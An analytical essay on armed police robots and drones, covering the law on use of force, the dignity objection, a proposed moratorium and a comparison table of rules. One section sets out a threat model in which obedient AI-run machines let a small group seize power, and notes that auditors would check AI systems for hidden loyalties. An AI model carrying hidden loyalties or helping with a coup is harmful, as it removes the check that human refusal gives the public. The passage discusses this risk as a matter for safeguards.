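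Adding a weapon could increase the total amount of force. An operator may find it easier to hurt someone on a screen than someone in the same room, and when several people share the decision, each may feel less responsible for it. But a group in a quiet control room may also calm each other down. Isaacs and colleagues want more research on these effects. Less-lethal weapons do not always replace guns. Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that after Chicago gave Tasers to its patrol officers in 2010, Taser use rose sharply, at first with little reduction in other kinds of force. They found no evidence that officers fired their guns less.

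If distance removes the danger to an officer, the law should expect more of her. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court told judges to make allowance for officers who must make split-second decisions in dangerous situations. An officer piloting a machine from an office 1,000 miles away may still have to act fast to save others, but she has no reason to fear for her own life, so judges should not make the same allowance for danger to her.

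Supporters also expect machines to be more consistent, because they do not get tired, angry or scared. But a machine can also repeat a mistake consistently. If its training data lead it to rate black teenagers as more threatening, every copy will share that fault, whereas police officers differ from one another. Someone who broke into the control system could also turn the weapons on the people they are meant to protect.

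### Does it matter who, or what, strikes?

Some opponents would reject autonomous force even if it caused fewer injuries. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life and reduces its target to data points, which violates human dignity. A bullet has no such understanding either, but somebody has normally decided to fire it at a particular person, whereas nobody makes that decision when an autonomous weapon fires.

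The dignity argument is hard to apply consistently. Suppose that autonomous pepper drones ended armed standoffs with half as many deaths. Many of the surviving suspects would presumably rather be alive than have had a human decide to shoot them. Banning the drones on grounds of dignity alone would lead to the deaths of some of the people whose dignity the ban protects. The argument is more convincing for deliberate killing, where a state ends a life without anyone having considered it, than for a spray that wears off in an hour.

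Part of the argument holds in either case. A person who faces an officer can explain, plead or give up, and the officer can respond. Police could require any machine used to apply force to let the target speak to a person and surrender to one. This would also make it clearer who is responsible for the result. Heyns raised a form of the responsibility gap in a speech that Common Dreams (2014) reported, when he asked who would be responsible if officers were less personally involved in using force.

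### Officers who refuse

Another objection is political. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If machines replaced them, a small group could act without their consent.

Refusing orders to use force has sometimes mattered a great deal. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. At other times refusal has changed little. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed him, and other units killed hundreds of people, possibly more. In 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men that they could opt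 out of shooting the Jews of a Polish village. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted the offer at once.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but a leader cannot be sure in advance who will refuse. If each of 1,000 officers has a 5% chance of disobeying an order to fire on a crowd, about 50 will probably disobey, and their example may persuade others. A thousand machines with the same software will all obey or all refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors to check them for hidden loyalties. A machine built this way might refuse an illegal order more dependably than a police battalion, as long as nobody who wants the order carried out can change its software.

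This danger exists even without autonomous weapons. Isaacs and colleagues cite predictions that one officer could supervise dozens of robots. If each operator controlled 25 machines, a leader would need only 40 people to run 1,000 of them, and could choose the most loyal. The argument has almost no weight against a single pepper drone, but it is a reason to limit how much of a country's police force machines can replace, and to divide control of the machines between several authorities.

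### A moratorium until somebody has studied it

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on robots that deploy lethal or less-lethal force. Police could not arm a robot for use against people, use one in a way reasonably likely to injure somebody, or use one to threaten anyone. Because a machine can coerce somebody by standing in a doorway, a separate rule would stop police robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except to rescue them or keep them away from a hazard.

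The group gives two reasons for the moratorium. US police already face too little oversight and have too much legal protection when they do wrong, which makes armed robots unreasonably risky for now. Researchers also know too little about how these machines affect people. The moratorium could last until a task force had examined the products, public opinion and the safeguards needed. The task force would include people from the communities most likely to face the robots, and it might also recommend removing immunity from liability for reckless or negligent injuries.

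A moratorium on lethal force by robots would take little away from police, since US police have used a robot to kill only once, in Dallas. The drawbacks of a moratorium on less-lethal force are less clear. If Newsom is right that police already use robots to get gas to barricaded suspects, some officers would have to go closer or use firearms instead. Neither he nor the Policing Project gives figures on how often police use robots this way. A state could require police to report every such use for a year, then use those reports to decide whether to allow an exception.

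The proposals differ in whom and what they cover:

| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | Ground robots | Drones | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law of 2018 | Anyone flying outdoors | No | Yes, with dangerous weapons | In force |
| California's AB 2681 | Everyone, including police | Yes | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York City's bill | The city's police | Yes | No | In committee |
| Policing Project's moratorium | Police agencies | Yes | Yes | Proposal |

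A moratorium on police robots would not clearly apply to Campus Guardian Angel, because a private company employs the pilots. Legislators who want to control robotic force would have to regulate its use by anyone, including private companies. Otherwise a police department could avoid the moratorium by hiring a contractor.
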